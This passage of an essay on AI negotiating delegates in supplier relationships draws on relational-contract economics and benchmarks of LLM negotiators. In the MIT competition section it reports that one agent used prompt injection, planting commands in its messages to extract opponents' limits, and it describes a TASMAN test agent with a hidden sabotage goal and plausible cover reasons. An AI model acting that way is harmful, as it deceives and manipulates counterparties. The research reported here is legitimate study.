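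Giving an AI delegate a score with several terms is easy. The food company can write that a quality point counts as 6 and each day of later payment as a certain fraction of a cent, and the delegate can apply these weights to hundreds of offers. It can also ask each supplier for several combinations of price and quality, which a human buyer would need a lot of time to compare. This removes one practical reason for choosing on price alone.

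The company has to decide whether to show suppliers the formula. A supplier can't choose the best quality for the company without knowing how much the company will pay for it. But telling a single supplier that extra quality is worth 6 a point encourages it to charge nearly 6. Disclosure is much safer with several competing suppliers, because one that charges the full value may lose the contract to one that doesn't. A delegate bargaining with only the current supplier may therefore have good reason to keep its weights private, even though this somewhat reduces quality.

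Checking suspiciously low bids may also become faster. Turin's engineers needed several extra weeks to award contracts after the switch, whereas an AI delegate can read a cost breakdown and compare it with pulp prices or wages in minutes. The advantage may not last, since a supplier can use AI to write a convincing justification just as quickly. A delegate that looks up input prices will be harder to fool than one that only judges whether the explanation sounds reasonable.

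Someone still has to choose the weights. An AI can estimate what crushed boxes cost from past complaints and returns, but it can't settle how much the company should pay for better working hours at the box plant, because that depends on the company's priorities. Public authorities debate such weights openly and publish the result. In a private company, the person who writes the delegate's instructions may set them quickly, without realizing that she is making a decision.

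Someone also has to check what arrives, as the Italian utility's auditors did. The food company would have to test a sample of boxes in the damp warehouse, record the failures and include them in the delegate's next comparison of suppliers. Without those tests, the quality term in the score would measure only what the suppliers promised.

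## Repeated dealing: theory and field evidence on supplier relationships

In a one-off tender, the buyer has to protect quality through the specification, the score and the inspection. The food company buys boxes every year, so it can also offer or withhold next year's order. The supplier then has a reason to keep promises that no court would enforce, such as using good board where the specification is vague or finding extra stock before Christmas. A relational contract is an understanding that both sides keep because they value their future dealings.

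### What Macaulay found in Wisconsin

The law professor Stewart Macaulay described such understandings before economists had modeled them. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), he interviewed 68 businesspeople and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin. Many of their deals lacked a complete contract. One large maker of packaging materials checked its orders for five days in each of four years and found that in 60–75% of them, it had not agreed on terms and conditions with the customer or had not formed a binding contract at all. Buyers and sellers commonly exchanged printed forms with contradictory clauses on the back, and hardly anyone read those clauses.

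They seldom used the law to settle disputes either. A buyer who cancelled an order legally owed the seller its lost profit, but all ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked about this expected to pay only the seller's major expenses. One explained that "you don't read legalistic contract clauses at each other" if you want to do business again. Sellers wanted repeat orders and feared gossip among purchasing agents. Some salesmen and purchasing agents had dealt with each other for up to 25 years. Buyers needed goodwill in case of a shortage. Unusually demanding buyers became known, and Macaulay writes that they "tend to get no more than they can coerce out of suppliers".

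He called the study preliminary and warned that his choice of companies might bias it, since 17 of them made machinery and none made food or textiles. He also noted that buyers could test most of these products, which left little room for honest disagreement about quality.

Some of his interviewees thought a very detailed contract did harm, because the other side would do only what the contract required. An AI delegate can draft clauses for fifty unlikely events in a minute, so a company could easily end up with more such contracts than its suppliers like.

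### The profit that keeps a promise

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when the hope of repeat orders is strong enough to protect quality. They assumed that no court enforces promises and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. They also assumed that if a firm cheats one customer, all the others hear about it. Even then, a firm will cheat unless it earns a continuing profit that it would lose by cheating.

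A simple version of their condition fits the packaging contract. Suppose the supplier has promised board that holds up in damp conditions, but the contract does not define this well enough to prove a breach. Each year, the supplier earns π more than it could by using its machines for someone else. By switching to weaker board for a year, it could save an extra g, but the company would discover this before the next renewal and never buy from it again. The supplier weights next year's money by δ relative to this year's, where δ is between 0 and 1.

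If the supplier keeps its promise every year, its profits are worth

π + δπ + δ²π + … = π/(1 − δ)

If it cheats, it gets π + g this year and nothing afterwards. Keeping the promise is at least as good when π/(1 − δ) ≥ π + g. Subtracting this year's π from both sides gives

**δπ/(1 − δ) ≥ g**

The left side is the value of the future business, and the right side is the gain from cheating. Suppose the supplier earns half a cent on each of two million boxes, so π is $10,000, and using weaker board would save it 3 cents a box, so g is $60,000. With δ = 0.9, the future business is worth $90,000 and the supplier keeps its promise. If the company's delegate bargains the price down by a quarter of a cent, π falls to $5,000 and the future business is worth only $45,000, so the supplier does better by cheating.

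| Situation | Value of future business | Gain from cheating | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| π = 10, δ = 0.9 | 90 | 60 | Yes |
| Harder bargaining cuts π to 5 | 45 | 60 | No |
| π = 10, but each year the company has a 10% chance of changing supplier anyway | 43 | 60 | No |
| π = 10, but the company notices weak board only half the time | 45 | 60 | No |

The quarter-cent saves the company $5,000 a year. At the same δ of 0.9, that saving would be worth only $50,000 today even if it lasted forever. One year of weak boxes could easily cost more than that in damaged goods.

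Some price cuts are safe under this condition. The promise holds as long as π is at least 6.7, so the delegate could cut the supplier's profit from half a cent a box to a third of a cent. If π were 30, the company would be paying far more than necessary to keep the supplier honest. But the delegate usually knows neither π nor g, and it can't tell from the price alone when it is getting close to the limit.

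The third row of the table shows a drawback of threatening to leave. A delegate that invites rival bids every year may get a better price, but it also makes the current supplier less sure of next year's order. This matters less if the supplier has other things to lose. Klein and Leffler point out that equipment or advertising a firm could not resell can also guarantee its conduct, so a supplier that bought machinery only for this company's boxes has an extra reason to keep the order.

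### When the buyer makes a promise too

In this calculation, the supplier maintains quality only to keep its future profit. The company could also promise a bonus if the boxes survive the damp season. Suppose π has fallen to 5, and the company lowers the basic payment by 15 and promises 15 back if the boxes hold up. If they do, the company pays no more than before and the supplier's yearly profit is still 5. But if the supplier cheats, it now loses the bonus of 15 as well as future business worth 45. Together these equal the 60 it would gain by cheating, so it again has just enough reason not to cheat.

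However, courts cannot enforce the bonus if they cannot judge the boxes, so the company has to be willing to pay it. A delegate scored on price has no reason to pay, because it has already secured the lower basic payment and the bonus would only add to the cost. A price score can therefore harm quality in two ways, by cutting the supplier's profit and by making the buyer's promises worthless.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, published in 2002, study promises of this kind between a firm and its supplier, and between a firm and its employee. Both sides can see how good the product is, but neither could prove it to an outsider. They show that a promise can last only if the total temptation to break it, adding both sides together, is no larger than the value of what both would lose:

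total temptation ≤ (surplus with the relationship − surplus without it) / r

Here r is the interest rate, and each surplus is a yearly amount. The condition does not depend on how the two sides divide the surplus, because they can adjust a fixed payment until each has enough to lose. In *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003), Jonathan Levin extended the theory and found that the best arrangement can often repeat the same simple terms every period. He also found that when only the buyer can judge performance, the parties sometimes have to end the relationship after a bad result, even if the supplier did nothing wrong, because otherwise the buyer could save money by always claiming to be disappointed.

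The condition implies that an AI delegate can reduce the two sides' joint surplus by making it easier to find and compare other suppliers. Suppose the relationship creates a surplus of 36 a year and the best arm's-length deal creates 30. At an interest rate of 10%, the difference has a present value of 60, enough to support a promise that involves a total temptation of 50. If an AI delegate raises the surplus from arm's-length deals to 33, the present value of the difference falls to 30. The promise can no longer be sustained, and the surplus falls from 36 to 33 a year. Baker and colleagues prove a related result for promises within a firm, where a mediocre market alternative can be good enough to prevent a better arrangement.

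The supplier may also not know how much the company values the relationship. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) analyzes a principal who knows how good its alternatives are while the other side does not. If the other side has the bargaining power, the principal wants to exaggerate its alternatives to get a better deal. If the principal has the bargaining power, it wants to understate them so that its promises of future rewards look credible, and then break those promises. A delegate that bluffs about rival quotes may get a lower price, but it also tells the supplier that the company could easily leave.

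### Kenyan roses after the 2007 election

The value of a supplier relationship is hard to observe because normal years rarely test it. The violence after Kenya's December 2007 election tested many relationships at once. It kept workers away from some rose farms, which then had too few flowers for all their customers. The growers sold some roses directly to foreign buyers under informal agreements and could also sell at auction in the Netherlands.

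Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, used these auction sales to measure how much growers could gain by breaking their agreements. If a grower could earn an extra $3,000 by sending a week's roses to the auction but delivered them to its regular buyer as agreed, the future relationship must have been worth at least $3,000 to the grower. Macchiavello and Morjaria thus observed g and used the condition δπ/(1 − δ) ≥ g to infer a minimum value for the future relationship.

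They found that the value of the relationship limited how much the two sides traded, and that this value grew with the relationship's age. During the violence, deliveries were highest in relationships of intermediate age. Growers seem to have wanted to prove they were reliable. They had less reason to do so in new relationships, which were worth little, and in old ones, where the buyer already knew what to expect. A theory that growers simply protect their most valuable customers would not predict the lower deliveries in the oldest relationships.

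In an earlier draft, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2011) also reported that growers who kept their promises during the violence later had longer relationships, more orders and better prices. This is a correlation, and well-run farms might have done better anyway. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, sales returned to their previous level by the next season, and buyers preferred to stay with growers they trusted rather than search for new ones.

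The study is good evidence that the prospect of future business can lead firms to keep promises without a court to enforce them, and that suppliers choose whom to serve in a shortage. But it measured deliveries rather than the quality of the roses. The shock also came from violence, so the study can't show how many of these relationships would have survived buyers pressing for lower prices.

### General Motors and Toyota

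General Motors ran such a campaign after it put José Ignacio López in charge of its worldwide purchasing in 1992, when the company was losing billions of dollars. He reopened existing contracts, put parts through repeated rounds of bidding and demanded double-digit price cuts. He left for Volkswagen in March 1993. Contemporary accounts credited him with savings in the billions of dollars, but a figure for lower prices does not measure later costs.

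Much of the evidence for those later costs is anecdotal. Suppliers complained that GM's buyers had shown their designs to competitors, and people in the industry described suppliers who took their newest ideas to other carmakers first. The theory would predict such reactions. But the complaints came from firms that had just lost money, and these accounts don't show how common either practice was.

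Surveys provide firmer evidence about the relationships, though not about the parts. In 2005, the consultancy Planning Perspectives asked suppliers in North America to rate their dealings with the big carmakers. Toyota scored 415 and GM 114 on an index that runs to 500. The survey took place twelve years after López left GM, so other decisions by the company must also have contributed to its low score.

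Dyer and Chu (2003), in *The Role of Trustworthiness in Reducing Transaction Costs and Improving Performance*, studied 344 relationships between suppliers and carmakers in the United States, Japan and South Korea. The carmaker that suppliers trusted least had procurement costs five times as high as the most trusted one, because it spent much more of its time with suppliers on contracts and haggling. A score based on the price of parts would leave out these costs, since they come from the buying process. Here too, the comparison can't prove that distrust caused the higher costs.

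Toyota also pushes hard on price. In 2000, it set out to cut the cost of about 180 important parts by 30%. But it usually keeps its suppliers for many years and sends its own engineers to help them reach a target price. In the packaging example, a price cut of 5 matched by a cost reduction of 5 leaves the supplier's profit at 10, so the promise of quality still holds. Reopening a signed contract cuts the supplier's profit and gives it less reason to count on future orders.

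In February 1997, a fire destroyed a plant that made nearly all of Toyota's brake valves. Dozens of other firms improvised production of the valves without first settling how Toyota would pay them, and within about a week Toyota's factories were running almost normally. A buyer could hardly have written that help into a contract. This was a single incident, though, and the danger arose because Toyota relied so heavily on one plant. Toyota also owned shares in some of its main suppliers, including the one whose plant burned, so ownership as well as goodwill held the group together.

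The comparison makes it plausible that a price campaign can damage supplier relationships for a long time, but it does not establish that López's campaign made GM's cars worse. GM had been losing market share for years before he arrived, and none of these figures compares the quality of its parts before and after his price cuts.

### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

An AI delegate in a long relationship has to learn from past dealings and then use what it has learned. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested these two abilities separately in a framework called TASMAN. Five AI agents negotiated five issues in a project, such as its budget and location, each with four options. A deal passed if at least four agents accepted it. One agent had a secret goal of preventing agreement, but it had to give plausible reasons for its objections.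 The same five agents took part in 20 different negotiations of up to 15 rounds each.

After each negotiation, every agent gave each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1, and carried only these scores into the next negotiation. The researchers compared three ways of calculating the scores, including an older reputation formula. After five negotiations in the study's main setting, the honest agents ranked the saboteur below everyone else in 82.5–100% of their assessments.

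This knowledge alone did not help them reach agreement. The table shows results for Grok-4.1-Fast in a second setting, with one hard bargainer among the four honest agents.

| What the agents received | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Their own trust scores | 35.5–45.0% |
| Their own trust scores, with instructions on using them | 58.0–68.5% |
| Random scores, with the same instructions | 55.5% |

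The instructions raised the agreement rate by up to 23 points compared with agents that had no trust scores. Some of that gain may not have come from knowing whom to trust, because random scores also raised the rate somewhat, though that increase was within the range of chance. But when the researchers reused the scores the agents had formed without instructions and added only the instructions, agreement rose by 16.5–30.5 points, so the agents already had enough information to reach more agreements.

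The agents' private reasoning helps explain the failures. Often an honest agent rejected an acceptable deal along with the saboteur to hold out for a better one. It had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognized in only 0.8% of such cases that its own vote would decide the outcome. Gemini-2.5-Flash formed the most accurate trust scores but gained less from them, because it mostly ignored them when holding out for a better deal.

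Sarker and colleagues focused on these two models because the others either accepted deals that were bad for them or already agreed more than 94% of the time. Both are small, fast models, and stronger ones may make better use of what they know. The study measured agreement and each side's score for the terms, but involved no delivery of goods. The saboteur wanted no deal at all, so the experiment could not detect a supplier that signs willingly and then uses weaker board. The results do suggest that the food company's delegate could correctly record that a supplier had broken a promise and still choose that supplier's low quote, unless someone had told it how much weight to give the record.

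### Relationship capital

Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models the damage that a greedy offer does to later deals. A seller's AI agent makes offers to a buyer's AI agent, which will pay no more than a certain reference price. An offer above that price harms the relationship even if the buyer rejects it, because it reveals that the seller was willing to take advantage. Xie calls the stock of goodwill relationship capital, and represents its loss as a "distance" that starts at 1 and reduces the profit from later sales:

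next distance = 1 + ρ(current distance − 1) + γ × (excess over the reference price)

ρ is the share of old damage that remains after each period, and γ is the new damage added by each unit of excess. Xie's numerical examples use ρ = 0.78 and γ = 1.5. If the seller asks for 0.4 above the reference price, the distance rises from 1 to 1.6. The model divides profit by distance, so the same sale in the next period earns 63% of what it would have earned otherwise. If the seller doesn't exceed the reference price again, this recovers to 68% and then 73% in the following two periods. The seller has to weigh these losses against whatever it can gain today.

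The seller's agent keeps its offers below the reference price if it gives enough weight to future profit. This restraint disappears if the agent considers only the current sale, or if the seller can start again under a new identity. Xie notes that an agent trained only on its current margin ignores the future cost, and that better data about customers would help it exploit them more precisely but would not make it more restrained.

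The model is purely theoretical and concerns a seller that asks for too much rather than a buyer that offers too little. A supplier might react similarly to insulting offers, but Xie does not analyze that case. As evidence that customers remember prices, Xie cites Anderson and Simester's field experiment with shoppers who had recently paid more for an item that was later discounted. Those who saw the deeper discounts ordered 14.8% less over the next 28 months.

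### Why a delegate might undervalue the relationship

If a developer scores each practice negotiation separately, nothing that happens after signing can affect the reward, so the AI negotiator learns as if the future had no value. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tells models to be patient, but this instruction affects how they bargain within one negotiation and does not necessarily make them take the next contract into account.

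The problem remains when a score covers a whole year of deals but still counts only price. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has agents bargain repeatedly with the same simulated suppliers. It measures what they gain in each session and how quickly they bring the price of a regularly bought product down toward the lowest the supplier would accept. The best price so far becomes the starting point for the next round. An agent that left its supplier with enough profit to protect quality would score poorly on these measures.

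The delegate may also have no memory of earlier deals. If it starts each January's negotiation with only last year's contract, it will have no record that the supplier worked through a weekend in November to replace a damaged delivery. It will treat that supplier like any other firm with the same quote. A supplier that expects this has less reason to do such favors.

Finally, the supplier may doubt that good treatment will last. The company can replace the model or rewrite its instructions overnight, and the supplier might notice only when the next negotiation turns hostile. If the supplier thinks there is a 10% chance each year that a new delegate will permanently take away all its profit, the value of its future business falls from 90 to 43, as it did when the company had a 10% chance of changing supplier. The promise of good board then fails even though the present delegate has done nothing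 wrong.

### Whether an AI could be the better partner

Human buyers have some of the same faults. Purchasing managers change jobs, forget favors and focus on this year's bonus, and López stayed in his post for less than a year. An AI delegate could keep a complete record of every delivery, complaint and favor, and its successor could read all of it. The company could also give the delegate a fixed policy, such as renewing the contract without a tender, at a price that leaves the supplier half a cent of profit per box, as long as fewer than 1% of the boxes fail. A supplier that believed the company would keep to this policy could work out how much it would gain from good conduct.

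The difficulty is convincing the supplier that the company will follow its declared rule. Xie considers technical proof that an agent has followed such a rule, and gives a numerical example. Without proof, the seller prices flexibly and the buyer protects itself with strict demands. When proof is available, the seller commits to restraint, the buyer relaxes its demands, and the seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10 before the cost of the proof. A human negotiator could not offer such proof. But it would show only that the agent followed the rule in this deal, and the supplier also needs to know that the company will keep the rule next year. The supplier can know that only if the company would lose something by changing the rule, such as its reputation among other suppliers.

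A fixed policy also lacks some of the advantages of relational contracts. Baker and colleagues stress that an informal understanding lets the parties use their detailed knowledge and adapt to unexpected events. A delegate with only a rule about failed boxes would have no guidance when the price of pulp doubles, and a supplier that knew the 1% limit could aim for 0.9%.

An AI negotiator can use its records to reward a supplier that helped in a crisis, or to open each year's negotiation with the lowest price that supplier ever accepted. Which it does depends on whether its instructions or training place any value on the supplier's continued goodwill.

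## Simulated negotiations between AI agents

Researchers have mostly tested AI negotiators by having them bargain with one another in simulations. A simulation can repeat the same deal thousands of times and record every offer, which no company could do with its real suppliers. But it usually ends when the agents agree. No goods are delivered, so researchers can't check their quality.

### A competition with four scores

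*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at MIT in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Every agent ran on the same small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so the agents differed only in their instructions. In the first round, 254 agents negotiated the price of a used table. In the second, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Each agent met every other agent in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations.

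The organizers scored four things:

- **Value claimed.** In the price negotiations, this was the difference between the agreed price and the agent's best outside offer. In the two contracts, each possible term earned the agent a fixed number of points.
- **Value created.** This was the sum of both sides' points. It applied only to the contracts, where the sides had different priorities and could both gain by trading one term for another.
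- **Subjective value.** The counterparty rated the negotiation on the Subjective Value Inventory, the questionnaire that Curhan and colleagues had developed for human negotiators.
- **Efficiency.** This was the number of messages, with fewer counting as better.

An agent that reached no deal received nothing in a price negotiation and 500 of a possible 3,500 points in a contract negotiation.

One of the best agents at claiming value used prompt injection, planting commands in its messages to make its opponents reveal their limits. Its counterparties' ratings put it in the bottom 12% of agents, which lowered its overall result. It would have placed near the top if the contest had been scored on price alone. However, the agent with the most points in the two contracts, which had been instructed to prepare at length before making an offer, also received the second-highest ratings.

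### What warmth and dominance gained

Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on how much it emphasized warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, and dominance, such as firmness and pressing one's own interests. Vaccaro and colleagues then compared these ratings with the results. The table shows the estimated effect of a 50-point increase in each rating on what the agent gained for itself.

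| Negotiation | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, completed deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, completed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table price | +$6 | −$6 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Chair price | +$3 | No clear effect | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points | No clear effect | +28 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | No clear effect | No clear effect |

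Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, though usually on slightly worse terms. Between 25% and 37% of the negotiations failed, depending on the scenario, so avoiding a failure was worth more than getting a better price. Warmth would help less for a buyer who has a good alternative supplier and loses little when talks break down.

Dominance brought small gains in two of the four scenarios. Vaccaro and colleagues also write that dominance raises the risk of failure, but their evidence is indirect. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal. The direct link between dominance and the share of completed deals was not statistically clear in any scenario.

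These results are correlations. Every agent faced every other, so warm agents can't have done well by meeting easier opponents. But entrants wrote their own instructions, and those who wrote friendly ones may also have written better ones in other ways. Isolating the effect of warmth would require comparing copies of the same instructions with and without friendly wording. The two traits together also explained only about 1% of the variation in gains across negotiations in the rental contract scenario and 0.2–0.3% in the other three.

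The ratings of subjective value came from AI agents, which makes them a weaker measure of the relationship than they first appear. Vaccaro and colleagues checked the method by having an AI rate 228 negotiations from a human participant's point of view, and its ratings correlated moderately (0.58) with the humans' own.

A larger problem is that the ratings depended almost entirely on whether the agents reached a deal. In the table negotiation, 50 more points of warmth raised the counterparty's rating by about half a point overall, but by only 0.02 points in completed deals, where the ratings hardly varied. The study of job offers found that people who have all reached a deal can still feel very differently about it. The food company needs to know whether its supplier signed gladly or resentfully, and these ratings would barely have differed between the two.

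The way entrants revised their instructions may be the most relevant result for commercial AI delegates. Many of them assumed that a ruthless agent would do best, according to MIT Sloan. After seeing how their agents performed in the first round, the 157 people who entered both rounds made their instructions less warm and more dominant on average. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest competitive pressure as a possible reason. If so, a public ranking led designers to make their agents bargain harder, even though the ranking included the counterparty's rating and warmer agents tended to get better results.

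The competition's organizers told every agent to behave as if it had "never learned anything about negotiation" and to follow only the entrant's advice. This made it easier to attribute results to the instructions, but it limits what the competition can show about a model's own habits. It may also have suppressed the concern for unstated wishes that could protect quality in an ordinary delegate.

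### Patience as a setting

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. The buyer had private information about demand, and the two sides bargained over a quantity and a total payment. Their prompts included the formulas for profit.

The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus, before delay costs. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in a theoretical benchmark for perfectly rational parties. With delay costs included, the extra rounds destroyed 21–34% of the possible surplus, depending on how patient the parties were.

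That loss depends heavily on how much of the surplus each extra round removes. At 10% per round, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first. The paper treats its delay costs as a stress test, and two programs that exchange offers in seconds would normally lose almost nothing over three rounds. The delay could be expensive if a manager had to approve every offer while the warehouse ran out of boxes.

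More rounds can also lead to better contracts. The most capable models averaged 3.25 rounds and achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus, while the least capable averaged 2.75 rounds and achieved 91.0%. The least capable models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the most capable models never did.

The strongest influence on how the two sides divided the surplus was how patient their prompts told them to be. It explained 90% of the variation that came from the factors the experimenters changed. Bargaining theory predicts a strong effect of this kind. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two sides take turns to propose a division of a surplus of 1. A round of delay reduces the value of the surplus to a fraction δB of what it was for the buyer and δS for the seller, so a higher δ means more patience. Each side offers the other just enough to make waiting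 pointless. If the buyer keeps x when it proposes, and the seller keeps y when it proposes, then

1 − x = δS·y and 1 − y = δB·x

Solving these for x gives the buyer's share when it makes the first offer:

**x = (1 − δS) / (1 − δB·δS)**

If both sides have a δ of 0.9, the buyer gets 53%. If the buyer's δ rises to 0.95, its share rises to 69%, because the buyer loses less by waiting, so the seller has to offer more to prevent a delay.

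A human purchasing manager can't simply choose a higher δ, because her patience depends on how much stock she has and when she needs the next delivery. But she can write any value into the prompt of an AI agent that negotiates for her. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* therefore separates economic patience, the principal's real cost of delay, from strategic patience, the figure the principal gives the agent. Setting strategic patience above economic patience is a precise way to send a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than its principal.

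The highest setting isn't always best, because a delegate that treats delay as nearly harmless may hold out for a larger share while the real surplus shrinks. The best setting in the study varied with the model and its role. The agents also knew each other's stated patience, whereas a real supplier would have to guess the buyer's. If the supplier responds by raising its own delegate's δ to 0.95, the buyer's share in Rubinstein's model falls back to 51%.

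The principal only partly controls how the agents divide the gains from a deal. When each model bargained against a copy of itself under the same prompting, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a market for real books, the choice of model also affected the results more than the instructions did.

Of the variables in these studies, strategic patience comes closest to controlling how hard an agent pushes for money, since increasing it can bring the principal more of a measured gain. However, the contract covered only quantity and payment. A supplier with a smaller share could not recover its profit by using lighter board, so the study could not detect any loss of quality.

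### Hard opening offers in the Yale study

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models buy and sell consumer goods in 15,000 negotiations. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings. In 400 of these listings, some price would have benefited both sides, and in the other 200 none would. This appears to be the Yale analysis of 15,000 negotiations that drew attention in December 2026 through notices such as Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The notice calls the models "leading", but those in the paper date from 2025.

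OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its reservation price, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and then conceded fastest. It kept 77% of the surplus as a seller and 47% as a buyer. When a worthwhile deal was possible, it reached agreement in about 96% of negotiations as a seller and 98% as a buyer. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but got only 24% of the surplus and had the lowest agreement rate, 86%.

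A negotiator can therefore open with a hard offer without losing many deals, if it makes concessions afterwards. This is compatible with the MIT results, since an agent can ask for a high price in a friendly way. But the five models differ in many ways besides their opening offers, so comparing them can't show how much of o3's success came from that tactic.

When o3 was the buyer and no price could benefit both sides, the seller agreed to a price that lost it money in 5% of negotiations on average, and in 11.5% when the seller was GPT-4.1. A real supplier that discovered such a mistake after signing would have a strong reason to save money on the goods.

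The score also counted only the price and left side offers unmeasured, even though the prompt encouraged agents to explore bonuses and bundles. Suppose a seller offers free delivery, which costs it $30, to raise the price by $20. Its score rises by $20 although it has lost $10. A buyer's agent could also score higher by giving up a valuable warranty for a small discount. Bergemann and colleagues leave negotiations over delivery terms and warranties to future work. Researchers might be able to use the side offers in the existing records to check whether agents made such trades, but they would first have to estimate what each extra was worth.

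### Comparisons with people

People are a useful comparison for AI negotiators because they bring habits of fairness and caution without being instructed to. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), including researchers from Google DeepMind, had 216 people trade colored chips in groups of three. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player had private values for the other colors, between 10 cents and a dollar, and kept the money gained from trading. The researchers then repeated the games with language models and with Bayesian agents, which are programs that estimated the other players' values from the trades those players accepted or refused.

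The Bayesian agents gained the most, although the other players rejected many of their offers. GPT-4o gained about as much as the people did, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gained less. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, but both language models often offered more than they requested, sometimes five chips for one. Many of the models' proposals would have lost them money.

GPT-4o and a person would look equally good if judged only on surplus. Qian and colleagues conclude that negotiators with equal scores can still differ in important ways in their conduct. In a supplier relationship, such differences could affect how the other side behaves after signing, but the chip game ended after nine turns, and the players had no later dealings in which to respond.

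*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four small OpenAI models in negotiating the sale of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, but neither knew the other's limit. The typical human pair settled at the midpoint, $230,000. As buyers, all four models anchored their offers at $225,000, and two usually closed the deal at that price.

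The sellers contributed to what looks like very hard bargaining by the buyers. Each model bargained against a copy of itself, and as a seller it often revealed its limit early, against its instructions. The models also responded poorly to changes in bargaining power. Shah and colleagues varied the alternatives and time pressure for one or both sides, but GPT-4.1-nano still settled at the seller's best price, $235,000, in four of the six scenarios. People who split the difference may be following a social rule as much as a strategy, so a delegate that doesn't follow the rule could get a better price but annoy a supplier that expects a compromise.

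Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models do not negotiate better. They tested only four small models, which is weak evidence for this, and both the supply-chain benchmark and the Yale study found large differences between weaker and stronger models. *PieArena* (2026) used negotiation cases from business schools and collected 167 sessions between people and over 25,000 between AI agents. *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* reports that the project's agents outperformed trained Yale MBAs. The cases used fixed formulas to value each outcome, so the result demonstrates skill at reaching a stated goal.

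### What the benchmarks score

AI researchers study negotiation partly because it is easy to score. Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues (2024) recommended it as a test of strategy because it has a structured outcome, namely whether the parties close a deal and, if so, at what price. Later studies have added more deal terms and measures but still omit most of what a buyer learns after signing.

| Study | What the agents negotiated | What it measured | What it could not detect |
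|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrokni and colleagues | A price | Agreement and closing price | Any other term |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Two prices, a job contract and a rental contract | Each side's gains, counterparty ratings, number of messages | Conduct after signing, terms without points |
| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | Quantity and payment | Profits, delay, loss-making contracts | Quality, future orders |
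| Bergemann and colleagues | Prices of consumer goods | Price against each side's limit, agreement, loss-making deals | The value of side offers, the condition of the goods |
| Qian and colleagues | Trades of colored chips | Money gained, patterns of offers | Later reactions to unfair offers |
| Shah and colleagues | The price of a house | Price, timing and size of concessions | Other conditions of sale |
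| *PieArena* | Business-school cases | Results under fixed formulas | Anything outside the formulas |

Adding terms to a negotiation does not by itself create a multitask problem. In the MIT rental contract, the agent knew how many points each term was worth, so every term was measured. A good result there suggests that an AI delegate can trade price against payment dates once someone tells it what the dates are worth. It is weak evidence of how a delegate would perform if it knew that weak boxes are bad but had no figure for the damage.

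### The missing experiment

None of these studies directly tested whether price pressure harms other terms, which would require varying the instruction about price in a negotiation with several terms and measuring the effect on the rest. The closest evidence is the effect of dominance on value created in the MIT contracts. Among completed deals, 50 more points of dominance were associated with about 7 fewer joint points out of roughly 4,300 in the employment contract, and 17 fewer out of roughly 5,500 in the rental contract. These losses are well under 1%, and they concern terms with known point values, where, in theory, an agent has the least reason to neglect anything it cares about.

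A better test could use the packaging contract. The supplier would offer the sturdy box at 47 cents and the lighter one at 45. The delegate could work out from last year's complaints that the lighter box causes 5 cents' worth of extra damage, but its instructions would not mention quality. Researchers would randomly give each delegate one of three instructions: "renew the contract on good terms", "get the lowest price you can", or "get the lowest price, because we will judge you on nothing else". If delegates chose the lighter box more often as the instructions emphasized price more strongly, the pressure on price would be displacing quality.

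About 200 negotiations under each instruction would usually be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 20% in the share choosing the lighter box. A fourth group could receive the strongest instruction together with the 5-cent figure for damage. If those delegates chose the sturdy box, the cause of the lighter choices would be missing information, which a company can supply; otherwise, better information would not be enough. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since each of Vaccaro and colleagues' rental negotiations cost less than a cent in computation at the prices they list.

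## What happens when a model is trained on price alone

In most of the simulated negotiations so far, researchers changed the instructions an AI negotiator received. Training on price changes the model itself.

AI researchers trained negotiators well before today's language models. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues trained models to divide items such as books, hats and balls through conversation, with each side valuing the items differently. In 2022, Green and Plunkett trained agents on records of past bargaining on eBay. Bergemann and colleagues recount that these agents beat people by making tougher opening offers and bargaining longer. In an April 2026 study, researchers rewarded a modern language model on price alone.

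### Rewarding a buyer for the discount

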